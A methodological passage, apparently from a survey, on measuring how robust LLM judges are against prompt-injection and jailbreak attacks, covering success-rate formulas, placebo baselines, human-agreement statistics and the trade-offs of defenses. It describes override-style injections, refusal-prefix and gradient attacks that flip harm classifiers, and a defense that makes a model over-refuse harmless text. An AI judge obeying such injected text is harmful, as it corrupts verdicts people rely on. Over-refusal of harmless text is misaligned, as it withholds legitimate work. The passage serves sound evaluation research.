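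The flip rate also includes noise. *Same Attack, Different Judge* resubmitted unchanged clean inputs to its judges twice, and the LLM judges changed their verdicts on 4.0 to 8.6 percent of the repeated cases. If a judge changes 8 percent of its verdicts without an attack, a 5 percent success rate is no evidence that the attack works. Choosing items by a single run adds to the noise. If a judge rejects a borderline answer nine times out of ten, that answer will usually enter the calculation as "correctly rejected," and then has a one in ten chance of flipping on the next run even without an attack. Testers can measure this noise by resubmitting the unaltered answers as a placebo. If 8 of the 160 flip in the example above, the attack accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points.

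### Scores, and the adjustment for quality

For a judge that gives scores, the simplest measure is the average change. Li and colleagues call it the score difference rate (SDR) in RobustJudge, the testing framework behind their comparison of 15 attacks:

$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s'_i - s_i)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the scores before and after the attack, and the factor 0.1 converts points on a ten-point scale into fractions. Because the SDR is an average, a value of 0.09 could mean that one essay in ten rose from 1 to 10, or that nine in ten gained a single point. If the pass mark is 5, the first attack moves a tenth of the essays from fail to pass, while the second may not change any result.

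The SDR also counts honest improvement as manipulation, so Li and colleagues subtract the change in their automatic measure of quality, *q*, which runs from 0 to 1. The result for each item is the improved score difference rate (iSDR):

$$\mathrm{iSDR}_i = 0.1\,(s'_i - s_i) - (q'_i - q_i)$$

For translations and summaries, *q* is the BLEURT score. For code, it is CodeBLEU, which compares a program's wording and structure with those of a reference program. If an edit corrects a mistranslated sentence and raises the judge's score by 3 points and *q* by 0.3, the iSDR is 0, as it should be, because the better translation deserves the higher score.

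The problem lies in how RobustJudge turns the iSDR into an attack success rate. It counts every item with an iSDR above zero, however small:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{iSDR}_i > 0]$$

The table applies this rule to four invented translations.

| Judge's score | Measured quality | iSDR | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 8 | 0.40 → 0.40 | +0.50 | Yes |
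| 3 → 8 | 0.40 → 0.90 | 0.00 | No |
| 3 → 3 | 0.40 → 0.38 | +0.02 | Yes |
| 3 → 2 | 0.40 → 0.25 | +0.05 | Yes |

In the third row the attack had no effect on the judge, and in the last row it lowered the attacker's score. It is reasonable for a judge to mark a text down when its quality drops a lot, but a judge that gives whole points can't lower its score by 0.02. BLEURT moves in such small steps that an iSDR of exactly zero must be rare. If an attack only changed both numbers slightly and at random, about half of the items would count as successes.

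Li and colleagues found this noise in their own check of CodeBLEU. They collected 113 pairs of programs in which the attack had left the main code intact and human auditors saw no change in how well it worked. CodeBLEU showed no change in 87 pairs and a change in the other 26. If the CodeBLEU score fell and the judge's score stayed the same, the attack would count as successful.

The subtraction also assumes that 0.1 on the quality measure equals one point from the judge. BLEURT's close match with human ratings was a rank correlation, which shows that it ranks translations in roughly the right order but not that the two scales have equal steps. For mathematics, *q* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As long as the answer stays wrong, only a rise in the judge's score counts, so the same formula is much stricter for mathematics than for translation.

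These flaws matter most when the shifts are small. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 82.8 percent, averaged over seven attacks, but its mean iSDR was only 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of 10. Li and colleagues write that attacks frequently alter GPT-5's decisions, but their measure doesn't record decisions, and they note elsewhere that a manipulated score need not change one. Attacks succeeded almost equally often against general-purpose judges (75.6 percent) and judges tuned for the task (75.5 percent), although the mean iSDR was 0.133 for the first group and 0.277 for the second. JudgeLM-13B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten judges, at 62.3 percent, but its mean iSDR of 0.170 was higher than GPT-5's.

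Other results don't depend on the threshold. An attack that tells the judge to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded on 99.7 percent of items against GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean iSDR of 0.86, close to the largest rise the scale allows. A threshold above the judge's normal variation, such as the two points Maloyan and Namiot required, would keep this result and discard most of the noise.

### Comparisons, and errors the judge makes anyway

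When the judge compares two responses, RobustJudge pairs the attacked answer with a good reference answer and shows them in both orders:

$$\mathrm{P\text{-}ASR} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i^{+} \neq r_{\mathrm{ref}}] + \mathbf{1}[p_i^{-} \neq r_{\mathrm{ref}}]\right)$$

Here *p⁺* and *p⁻* are the judge's choices in the two orders, and *r*_ref is the reference. Every failure to choose the reference counts as a successful attack, including failures that would have happened without one. A judge that always picked the first answer or guessed at random would score 50 percent on clean inputs. The strongest attack on translation averaged 51 percent. That could be a serious effect or almost none, depending on how often the same judges chose the reference before the attack.

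The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where the rate averaged over three attacks was 6.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0 percent for Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues treat this as a difference in robustness, but Mistral-7B may be unable to tell right from wrong solutions to competition problems. Guessing is a less likely explanation for code summaries, where the rate averaged 74.0 percent across four judges, but some judges might have preferred the poor summaries even without an attack.

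A second attack can sometimes substitute for the missing baseline. With one widely used prompt, Mistral-7B failed to choose the reference translation 96.3 percent of the time when the attacker's text made it look as if the judge's task was already complete. With the same prompt, it failed only 1.7 percent of the time under an attack that supplied fake reasoning. Unless the fake reasoning pushed the judge toward the reference, Mistral-7B must make few errors on these pairs without an attack, so the first attack caused nearly all of the 96.3 percent.

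*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 14 judges changed their choice when the two answers swapped places, with no attack involved. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, the rate ranged from 2.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini. If ties are not allowed, a judge that changes its choice picks the worse answer in exactly one of the two orders, so order alone would give GPT-4o-mini a pairwise failure rate of 19 percent. Order probably matters less in RobustJudge, where one answer in each pair is deliberately poor.

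Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal whether a judge is sensitive to order. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 14 judges from run to run but also the most sensitive to order, changing its choice on 18.9 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. A placebo test for comparisons therefore has to use both orders, as the attack does.

Li and colleagues also had one judge choose among 2 to 10 answers and counted how often it chose the attacked one. The success rate fell most sharply between two answers and three. Chance explains part of that drop, because a judge guessing at random would pick the attacked answer 50 percent of the time from two answers, 33 percent from three and 10 percent from ten.

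### One string or any of many

Many papers count an item as broken if at least one of *K* attempts works on it. This any-of-*K* success is the same item-by-item count as the worst case over several attacks, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) stresses that it is a share of items, not of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of success, the expected rate is

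$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Any-of-*K* rates are not comparable when they come from pools of very different sizes. Suppose each string independently has a 0.5 percent chance of flipping an item. The share of items flipped by at least one string is then 0.5 percent for one string, 4.9 percent for ten, and 99.1 percent for 936, although no string is better than the others. These sizes are realistic, since Zhao and colleagues tested ten strings and one of the pools in *AdvJudge-Zero* had 936.

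The formula assumes that every item is equally easy to flip, which is rarely true. The table compares this case with one in which half the items have a 1 percent chance of flipping per string and the other half never flip.

| Strings in the pool | All items at 0.5% | Half at 1%, half immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| 936 | 99.1% | 50.0% |

A test with ten strings barely distinguishes these two judges, even though one will eventually fail on every item and the other on only half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by assuming that the attack's probability of success varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of items still unbroken after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion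 to *N*^(−α), where a small α means that many items are nearly immune. If α is 0.5, halving the number of unbroken items takes four times as many tries.

The best real strings also tend to work on the same items. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the best string from the pool of 936 fooled the judge on 32.7 percent of items, and the best ten together fooled it on 61.5 percent. Ten independent strings, each as good as the best, would have reached 98 percent.

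*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a way to put pools of different sizes on the same footing. If *k* of *M* recorded attempts worked on an item, the chance that a random selection of *N* attempts includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

Averaging this over all items gives the any-of-*N* rate for any *N* up to the size of the pool. For an item that 47 of 936 strings can flip, a random ten would include a working string about 40 percent of the time. A tester could therefore compare ten strings from a large pool with a published set of ten. However, the attempts have to differ from one another. In one of the paper's experiments, the attack sent the same text 100 times to a model that ran with almost no randomness, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one.

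Comparing the success rates of attacks can be badly misleading if the attacks had different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its new jailbreak and 31 percent for an established one. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the old one had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each and with the model's randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, also with about 50 tries but with a different scoring judge. For an LLM judge, the equivalent baseline is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at least once when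 each is submitted unaltered *K* times.

Any-of-*K* scoring, which counts an item if at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, suits an attacker who can try many texts in private. If the attacker has only one try, the relevant figure is the success rate of a single string chosen beforehand on other items. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an item only if all *K* attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time would score 99.9 percent under any-of-10 and 0.1 percent under all-of-10.

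### Who decides that an attack worked

A tester can see an LLM judge's verdict but also has to determine whether it was wrong. For mathematics, the tester can check an answer key, and for code, running the program is often enough. For essays and summaries, the altered text has to be compared with the original, ideally by someone who doesn't know which is which. RobustJudge uses BLEURT for this comparison, but BLEURT is itself a model and makes errors.

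Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a success rate. If α now stands for the true rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the scoring model recognizes and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50 percent and the scoring model is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured rates are still 60 and 46 percent, because the scoring model makes different kinds of errors on each system. The distortion is worst when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 percent, the TPR is 90 percent and the FPR is 5 percent, the measured rate is almost 6 percent, and about 85 percent of the counted successes are false. A good defense makes real successes rare, so its results are especially sensitive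 to the scoring model's errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 study of judges that measure jailbreaks, has the largest set of human labels on this problem. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A first judge, StrongREJECT, flagged answers as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired workers to rate the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments, they agreed with 95 percent of the labels.

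Only 1,437 of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, or 22 percent, were harmful according to the human labels. The paper prints 78 percent because it attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold did not help much, since the AUC of the judge JailJudge on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. Polling all the judges did not solve the problem either, because they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict for some requests.

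The title overstates the result somewhat. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so these judges would do much better on a chatbot's full output. But a reported success rate counts the flagged answers as successes, so errors among them matter most.

Best-of-N benefits most from harmless answers being flagged as harmful, because it makes thousands of attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten wrong flags, and a test that needs only one will record a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. This correction accounts only for wrong flags. Nobody labeled the answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, had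 passed as safe, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown, and the corrected rates may be too low.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22 percent of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, a set of ten will include at least one harmful answer 92 percent of the time. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the real figure is likely to be lower. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that success rates for the same set of answers varied greatly depending on the judge.

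An attack score can mislead even when no second model judges the result. The attacking model that Nasr and colleagues found repeating strings was tested against StruQ. Its score was based on the perplexity of a target phrase, which measures how readily the defended model would produce that phrase. Repetition raised the score without actually breaking the defense.

Nasr and colleagues also needed people to check results. In their prize contest, a program decided whether each agent had carried out the attacker's task, but it was sometimes wrong, and human referees settled the appeals. A tester with thousands of apparent successes can check a random sample. If 90 out of 100 are real, the share of real successes overall is probably between 83 and 94 percent.

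## Measuring agreement with human labels on clean inputs

A judge that rejects every response has an attack success rate of zero, and if humans labeled 90 percent of the responses bad, it also agrees with the human labels 90 percent of the time. Those two figures alone would make it look excellent, even though it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Real evaluators can do worse than such a constant judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 responses from two chat models under a jailbreak attack. One human annotator had labeled 48 of them harmful. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 harmless responses, so it agreed with the annotator on 92 percent of all responses. A program that labeled every response harmless would have agreed on 95 percent.

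### Verdicts: agreement, kappa, precision and recall

Raw agreement, *p_o*, is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa compares it with *p_e*, the agreement we would expect if both kept their usual rates of approval but handed out the approvals at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = jh + (1-j)(1-h)$$

Here *j* is the share of items the judge approves and *h* is the share humans approve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the constant judge above, *j* is 0 and *h* is 0.1, so *p_e* is 0.9. Its raw agreement is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the moderation classifier had a kappa of 0.21, while GPT-4o with a prompt that spelled out the criteria for harm reached 0.81.

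Kappa also helps with a less extreme case, a defense that makes a judge stricter. Suppose humans approve 20 of 100 responses.

| | Undefended judge | Defended judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses approved | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Bad responses approved | 8 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Raw agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 65% | 89% |
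| Recall | 75% | 40% |

The defense removed seven wrong approvals and seven right ones, so raw agreement stayed the same. Kappa fell because a judge that approves so rarely would agree with these labels more often by chance.

Precision is the fraction of the judge's approvals that humans agree with, and recall is the fraction of good responses that the judge approves. Which matters more depends on the use. Low precision means rewarding bad responses when the judge supplies rewards in training, while low recall means failing students who should have passed when it grades exams. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) deliberately accepts low recall. Its judge, which decides whether a program has combined two versions of some code acceptably, had a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 64.6 percent on 292 human-labeled cases. The resulting success rates are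 therefore conservative estimates, which are fine for showing that a tool works at least that often. They are less suitable for ranking tools, because the judge may reject more of one tool's good solutions than another's.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of good and bad responses. The next table changes only that mix. Each of the two judges has the same chance as before of approving a good response, and the same chance as before of approving a bad one.

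| Share of good responses | Undefended: agreement, kappa | Defended: agreement, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.3%, 0.36 | 95.8%, 0.47 |
| 20% | 87.0%, 0.62 | 87.0%, 0.49 |
| 50% | 82.5%, 0.65 | 69.4%, 0.39 |

When good responses are rare, the defended judge has the higher kappa, even though it still rejects 60 percent of them. A developer could therefore make a defense look harmless by testing it on a set with very few good responses.

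Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for this reason. They recommend averaging the share of good responses the judge approves and the share of bad ones it rejects. This balanced accuracy is 82.5 percent for the undefended judge and 69.4 percent for the defended one, whatever the mix of good and bad responses, and 50 percent for any judge that always gives the same verdict. They also argue that correcting for chance is pointless when the true answer is known. This argument is good for arithmetic problems but weaker for essays, where the "true answer" is another person's opinion. It is safest to report both rates alongside kappa, so that readers can work out the result for a different mix.

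Other researchers replace kappa when one label dominates. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that kappa can then fall sharply even if two raters agree on the hard cases, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These are reasonable for checking whether two careful annotators agree, but they are a poor choice for testing a defense because the constant judge from the start of this section scores 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1.

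### Scores and comparisons

Kappa in its basic form treats all disagreements alike, which makes it unsuitable for scores. If a teacher gives an essay 8, a judge that gives it 7 is closer than one that gives it 2. The usual measure for scores is a rank correlation, which shows whether the judge and the humans put the responses in the same order. Spearman's version ranks the *n* responses once by the judge's scores and once by the human scores. If there are no ties, it is

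$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d_i* is the difference between the two ranks of response *i*. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Ties are common on a ten-point scale, and tied responses then share the average of their ranks, with ρ computed as the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

A rank correlation can't detect a judge that has become uniformly stricter. Suppose humans give five essays 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and a defended judge scores each one two points lower. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 5 the humans pass four essays and the judge passes two. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones would show the shift. If a threshold turns scores into decisions, agreement on those decisions has to be measured separately. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5 for harm. Its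 kappa with the annotator was 0.65 when a 3 or more counted as harmful and 0.31 when only a 5 did.

The choice of items can also distort a correlation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between judges' scores and human ratings of harm, even after averaging scores across several judges. But most of the plain refusals were missing from the labeled answers, and leaving them out tends to weaken any correlation.

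When judges compare two responses, raw agreement works reasonably well as long as the better response comes first as often as second. The standard program for running LLM judges on RewardBench, a set of paired responses, always put the better one first. According to *Reliability without Validity*, this gives every judge a kappa of 0, and a judge that always answered "A" would have had perfect raw agreement. With the order randomized, the kappas of 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it had the same flaw.

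### Agreement with another model

Human labels are expensive, but agreement with the undefended judge can't replace them because it doesn't measure accuracy. In the worked example, suppose the defended judge approved only responses that the undefended judge had also approved. The two would then agree on 86 of the 100 responses. A flawless judge would correct all 13 of the undefended judge's errors and so agree with it on 87. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a perfect judge from one that rejects most good responses. A defense that changed no verdicts would reach 100 percent agreement while keeping all 13 errors.

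The comparison is still useful for deciding which responses to label. When the two judges give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the 14 responses on which they disagree. Having people label those 14 would show which judge agrees with them more often, but not how good either judge is overall.

A stronger model is sometimes a better reference. Zhao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.91 between Master-RM and GPT-4o, almost the same as between Master-RM and their human labels. They could know this only because they had also collected human labels. But a judge trained on another model's labels may agree with that model partly because it has learned the same mistakes. The labels on Master-RM's ordinary training examples, for instance, came from the same model that had approved stock phrases in the failed training run.

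Models can also share mistakes without one having trained the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges had misclassified. Three of the judges were right on 51 to 59 percent of all answers but on only 17 to 30 percent of these. If a reference model makes the same errors as the judge under test, those errors count as agreement.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

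Humans don't always agree with one another, which limits how often a judge can agree with them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites 66 percent agreement among humans on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. A judge that agrees with individual voters 66 percent of the time may be doing as well as another voter would.

A judge's agreement with humans should be compared with the humans' agreement with each other on the same kind of items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which has a judge check chatbot responses for specific violations, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human raters and 0.76 between pairs of raters. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), the judge had to decide whether a model had abandoned its position under pressure. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.41 to 0.47, but two humans reached only 0.40 with each other on the same 30 items. Human agreement this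 low suggests that the criteria are unclear, and a test with these labels would have trouble detecting a defense that did moderate damage to the judge's accuracy.

The ceiling on agreement is higher when the judge is compared with a majority vote instead of a single annotator. Suppose three annotators are each right 90 percent of the time, independently. Any two of them would agree on 82 percent of yes/no items. A perfect judge would agree with any one of them on 90 percent and with their majority on 97 percent. Matching the majority more often than two annotators match each other therefore doesn't show that a judge is "better than human."

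A majority vote also discards how many raters agreed. Rejecting a summary that three of five people approved counts as the same error as rejecting one that all five approved. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of choosing only one. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts.

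### Refusals, flagged items and ties

A defended judge doesn't always return a verdict. A detector may block the submission, the model may refuse to judge it, or the output may not be readable as a verdict. Leaving these items out can hide most of the harm a defense does. Suppose that in the worked example a detector had blocked 10 of the 12 good responses that the defended judge failed to approve. If those 10 are left out, the judge approves 8 of 10 good responses, its raw agreement rises from 87 to 97 percent, and its kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.82.

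How to score a blocked item depends on what happens to it in use. If the system rejects blocked submissions, each one counts as a NO, or as the lowest score. If a person reviews them, they are a separate outcome, and the tester should report how many there are because each one adds to the reviewer's work. The same rule has to apply to attacks and clean inputs, so a developer who counts a blocked attack as a success for the defense must also count a blocked honest essay as a rejection.

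*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports the share of valid verdicts separately and divides by the number of verdicts it expected, not the number it received. Bellibatlu and colleagues also record refusals separately from unreadable output, because a developer can often fix the latter with a better output format. Missing verdicts can be common, and their rate can vary by model. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), the judging models failed to return a usable label for about 9.7 percent of 193,000 outputs, and some of the smaller models failed more often.

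Ties cause a similar problem. *Reliability without Validity* reports that its judges matched human preferences on MT-Bench 79 to 85 percent of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But it estimates chance agreement at about one third, and at that rate a raw agreement of 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.78. The remaining gap probably comes from ties, because kappa includes the items that humans called a tie and the raw figure excludes them. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 implies agreement on only about 65 percent of all items.

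### What the clean set needs

A judge's agreement with humans on one task is a poor predictor of its agreement on another. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests for human preferences, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, which tests for correctness. A clean set should therefore cover every task the judge will be used for, with responses from the kinds of writers or models it will judge. The set also needs enough good and bad responses to measure both error rates. With only 20 good responses, each one changes recall by 5 percentage points.

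The set must also include legitimate responses that look like attacks. If a user asks for a prompt for a customer-service chatbot, a good answer consists entirely of instructions to a language model. A student's essay on computer security may quote an injected command, and a code comment may tell the reader to ignore a warning. Defenses against instruction attacks are most likely to fail on these texts, and ordinary test sets contain few of them.

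*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with StruQ refused about 70 percent of 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override," including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. That model was acting as an agent, so the refusal rate for a judge could be quite different.

Developers can write harmless texts that resemble attacks, but invented examples may be too easy. *InjecGuard* (2024) used language models to generate 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words that are common in attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared texts made for testing with real ones from public collections. One of its detectors had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged about a third of the real harmless texts on security-related topics. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training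 data nearly eliminated false alarms on the texts made for testing but left many on the real ones. No threshold brought false alarms on the real texts down to 10 percent while keeping F1 at 0.95. Shire and Kim chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

Defenses can do less harm when the model is more capable. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tests a defense for models that decide whether a website is a phishing site, a task close to judging. The test includes little-known legitimate sites, because a defense that merely makes the model more suspicious would have little practical value. The defense did not noticeably harm the more capable models' verdicts on these sites.

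Results for attack-like texts should also appear separately. If 20 of 1,000 clean items are attack-like, a defense could reject all 20 and lower overall agreement by at most 2 percentage points.

### The 596 HarmBench completions

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, from June 2026, measured the same judges' agreement with human labels on clean inputs and their robustness to attacks. It used 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, taken from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their own classifier. Three people labeled each response, and the study used the majority label. Many responses came from jailbreaks, but they are still clean inputs for the judge because those attacks targeted the chatbot. The study compared HarmBench's classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

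Here a positive verdict means "harmful." The kappas below follow from the published precision and recall, which imply that 270 responses were harmful and 326 were not. The last column shows how often at least one of four harmless-looking additions, such as a polite introduction or a fictional frame, changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "not harmful."

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Kappa | Flipped by a surface attack |
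|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90.1% | 0.80 | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77.2% | 0.53 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57.1% | 0.06 | 100% |

A judge that called every response harmless would have been right 55 percent of the time, so Qwen2.5-3B was barely better than that despite its precision of 0.889. The classifier had an advantage because it was tested on its own validation set. The prompts for the other three judges were also not tuned, so their low recall may be partly due to the wording.

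The judges' ranking by recall or kappa held under the surface attacks, but their ranking by precision did not. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision but lost 83 percent of its correct "harmful" verdicts. However, the flip rates for the two Qwen models are based on only 47 and 16 responses, because the models recognized so few harmful responses before the attacks. Placing a single sentence of refusal before the harmful text flipped 39 to 88 percent of the three LLM judges' verdicts.

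The study then tested the classifier against two stronger attacks. A search over a fixed library of additions, guided by the classifier's probabilities, flipped 1 of 15 verdicts. A gradient attack using the classifier's weights added 20 optimized tokens after the harmful text and flipped 21 of 30, even though it ran for only 50 steps and the study had picked cases where the classifier was confident. The classifier was therefore less robust than it had seemed, but this did not reverse the ranking, because the study did not run the gradient attack on the other judges.

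Two annotators independently labeled 80 of the flipped responses to check that they were still harmful after these changes. The annotators agreed on 75. On review, the other five were all harmful, and in two of them the opening refusal had misled an annotator as it had the judges. The study reports raw agreement instead of kappa, which is reasonable because nearly every item had the same true label.

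The classifier's clean results did not reveal that a short gradient search could flip 70 percent of its confident verdicts. A robustness test alone would not have been enough either, because a judge that called everything harmful would never change its verdict. Such a judge would be useless, but this would show only in its scores against human labels, a precision of 45 percent and a kappa of 0.

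## How defenses lower attack success by judging worse

A defense can reduce attack success without helping the judge recognize attacks. If a judge rejected a random half of all submissions, attacks would succeed half as often, but honest submissions would also be accepted half as often. Many real defenses get part of their protection in a similar but less crude way. They can make a judge's verdicts less accurate in four main ways.

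A detector can block clean inputs. When Li and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of judges of machine translation, it let through only 43 percent of clean translations, and the rest would have received no verdict.

A defended judge can also ignore part of the text. Suppose a student's essay on computer security quotes an injected command and explains why it works. A judge trained to disregard instructions may ignore the quotation and mark the essay down for lacking an example. A cleaning step can have the same effect. In the study by Vo and colleagues, PromptArmor deleted legitimate text from search passages.

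Some defenses garble the text being judged. Retokenization, for example, breaks words into unfamiliar pieces, which makes the whole text look odd to a judge assessing whether a translation sounds natural.

A defense can also make the judge stricter with all answers. The version of Omni-Judge that Li, Wu and Liu hardened with only five attack strings rejected one in six correct answers.

These kinds of damage show up in different measurements. Blocking lowers the share of clean inputs that get a verdict, and strictness lowers recall. Garbling adds noise to the scores, which weakens their correlation with human ratings. Ignoring is the hardest to detect, because most clean test sets contain little text that a defended judge would skip.

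### Eight defenses for judges of translations

The 43 percent figure comes from RobustJudge, in which Li and colleagues tested eight defenses on translations between English and each of Chinese, German and Yoruba, in both directions. The table gives the results from the latest version of the paper. "Benign utility" is the paper's measure of how well the judge works when nobody is attacking it, and the last column is the standard deviation of that measure across the six directions, in percentage points.

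| Defense | Attack success | Change from undefended, in points | Benign utility | Spread of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | −32.0 | 43.3% | 23.4 |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | −38.1 | 40.0% | 25.3 |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | −32.4 | 66.7% | 30.1 |
| Retokenization | 16.8% | −42.9 | 29.7% | 13.5 |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93.4% | 5.4 |
| Sandwich | 63.8% | +4.1 | 92.2% | 5.9 |
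| Warning in the prompt | 61.8% | +2.1 | 93.0% | 5.5 |
| StruQ, adapted | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84.1% | 4.0 |

Retokenization stopped the most attacks but also reduced benign utility the most. Delimiters, the sandwich defense and the warning kept more than 92 percent of benign utility but did not reduce attack success. The LLM detector fell between retokenization and these three defenses on both measures.

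StruQ's small gain is doubtful. The attack success rate and the change in it imply an undefended rate of 66.3 percent in StruQ's row but 59.7 percent in the other seven. With StruQ, attacks succeeded about as often as they did against the undefended judge in the other rows.

The utility column mixes two measures. For the three detectors, it is the share of clean inputs that the detector accepted. For the other five defenses, it measures how closely the judge's scores on clean inputs matched its scores without the defense. A detector with 67 percent utility leaves a third of clean inputs without a verdict and doesn't change the scores of the rest, while a rewriting defense with the same utility might somewhat change the scores of nearly all of them.

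Neither measure is agreement with human labels, and a defense can also change scores for the better. Retokenization's 29.7 percent therefore shows only that it changed the scores a great deal. Most of the changes were very likely for the worse, but the figure doesn't prove it.

The results also vary widely between directions. The LLM detector's standard deviation of 30 points is possible only if it blocked more than half of the clean inputs in at least one direction. The means and standard deviations of all three detectors are consistent with acceptance rates that are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each direction had only ten clean inputs. If so, the perplexity filter accepted 26 of 60 translations and the LLM detector accepted 40 of 60.

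Comparing each defense with random blocking helps separate recognizing attacks from blocking in general. If a filter accepted 43.3 percent of submissions at random, and every blocked attack counted as a failure, attack success would fall from 59.7 to 25.9 percent. The perplexity filter, which accepted the same share of clean inputs, reduced it only to 27.7 percent. The windowed version reduced it to 21.7 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for random blocking at the same acceptance rate. These comparisons are rough because there were so few clean inputs, but neither filter did clearly better than random blocking. The LLM detector did, reducing attack success to 27.3 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for random blocking at its acceptance rate.

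All of these attack success rates probably underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defense and left them to future work.

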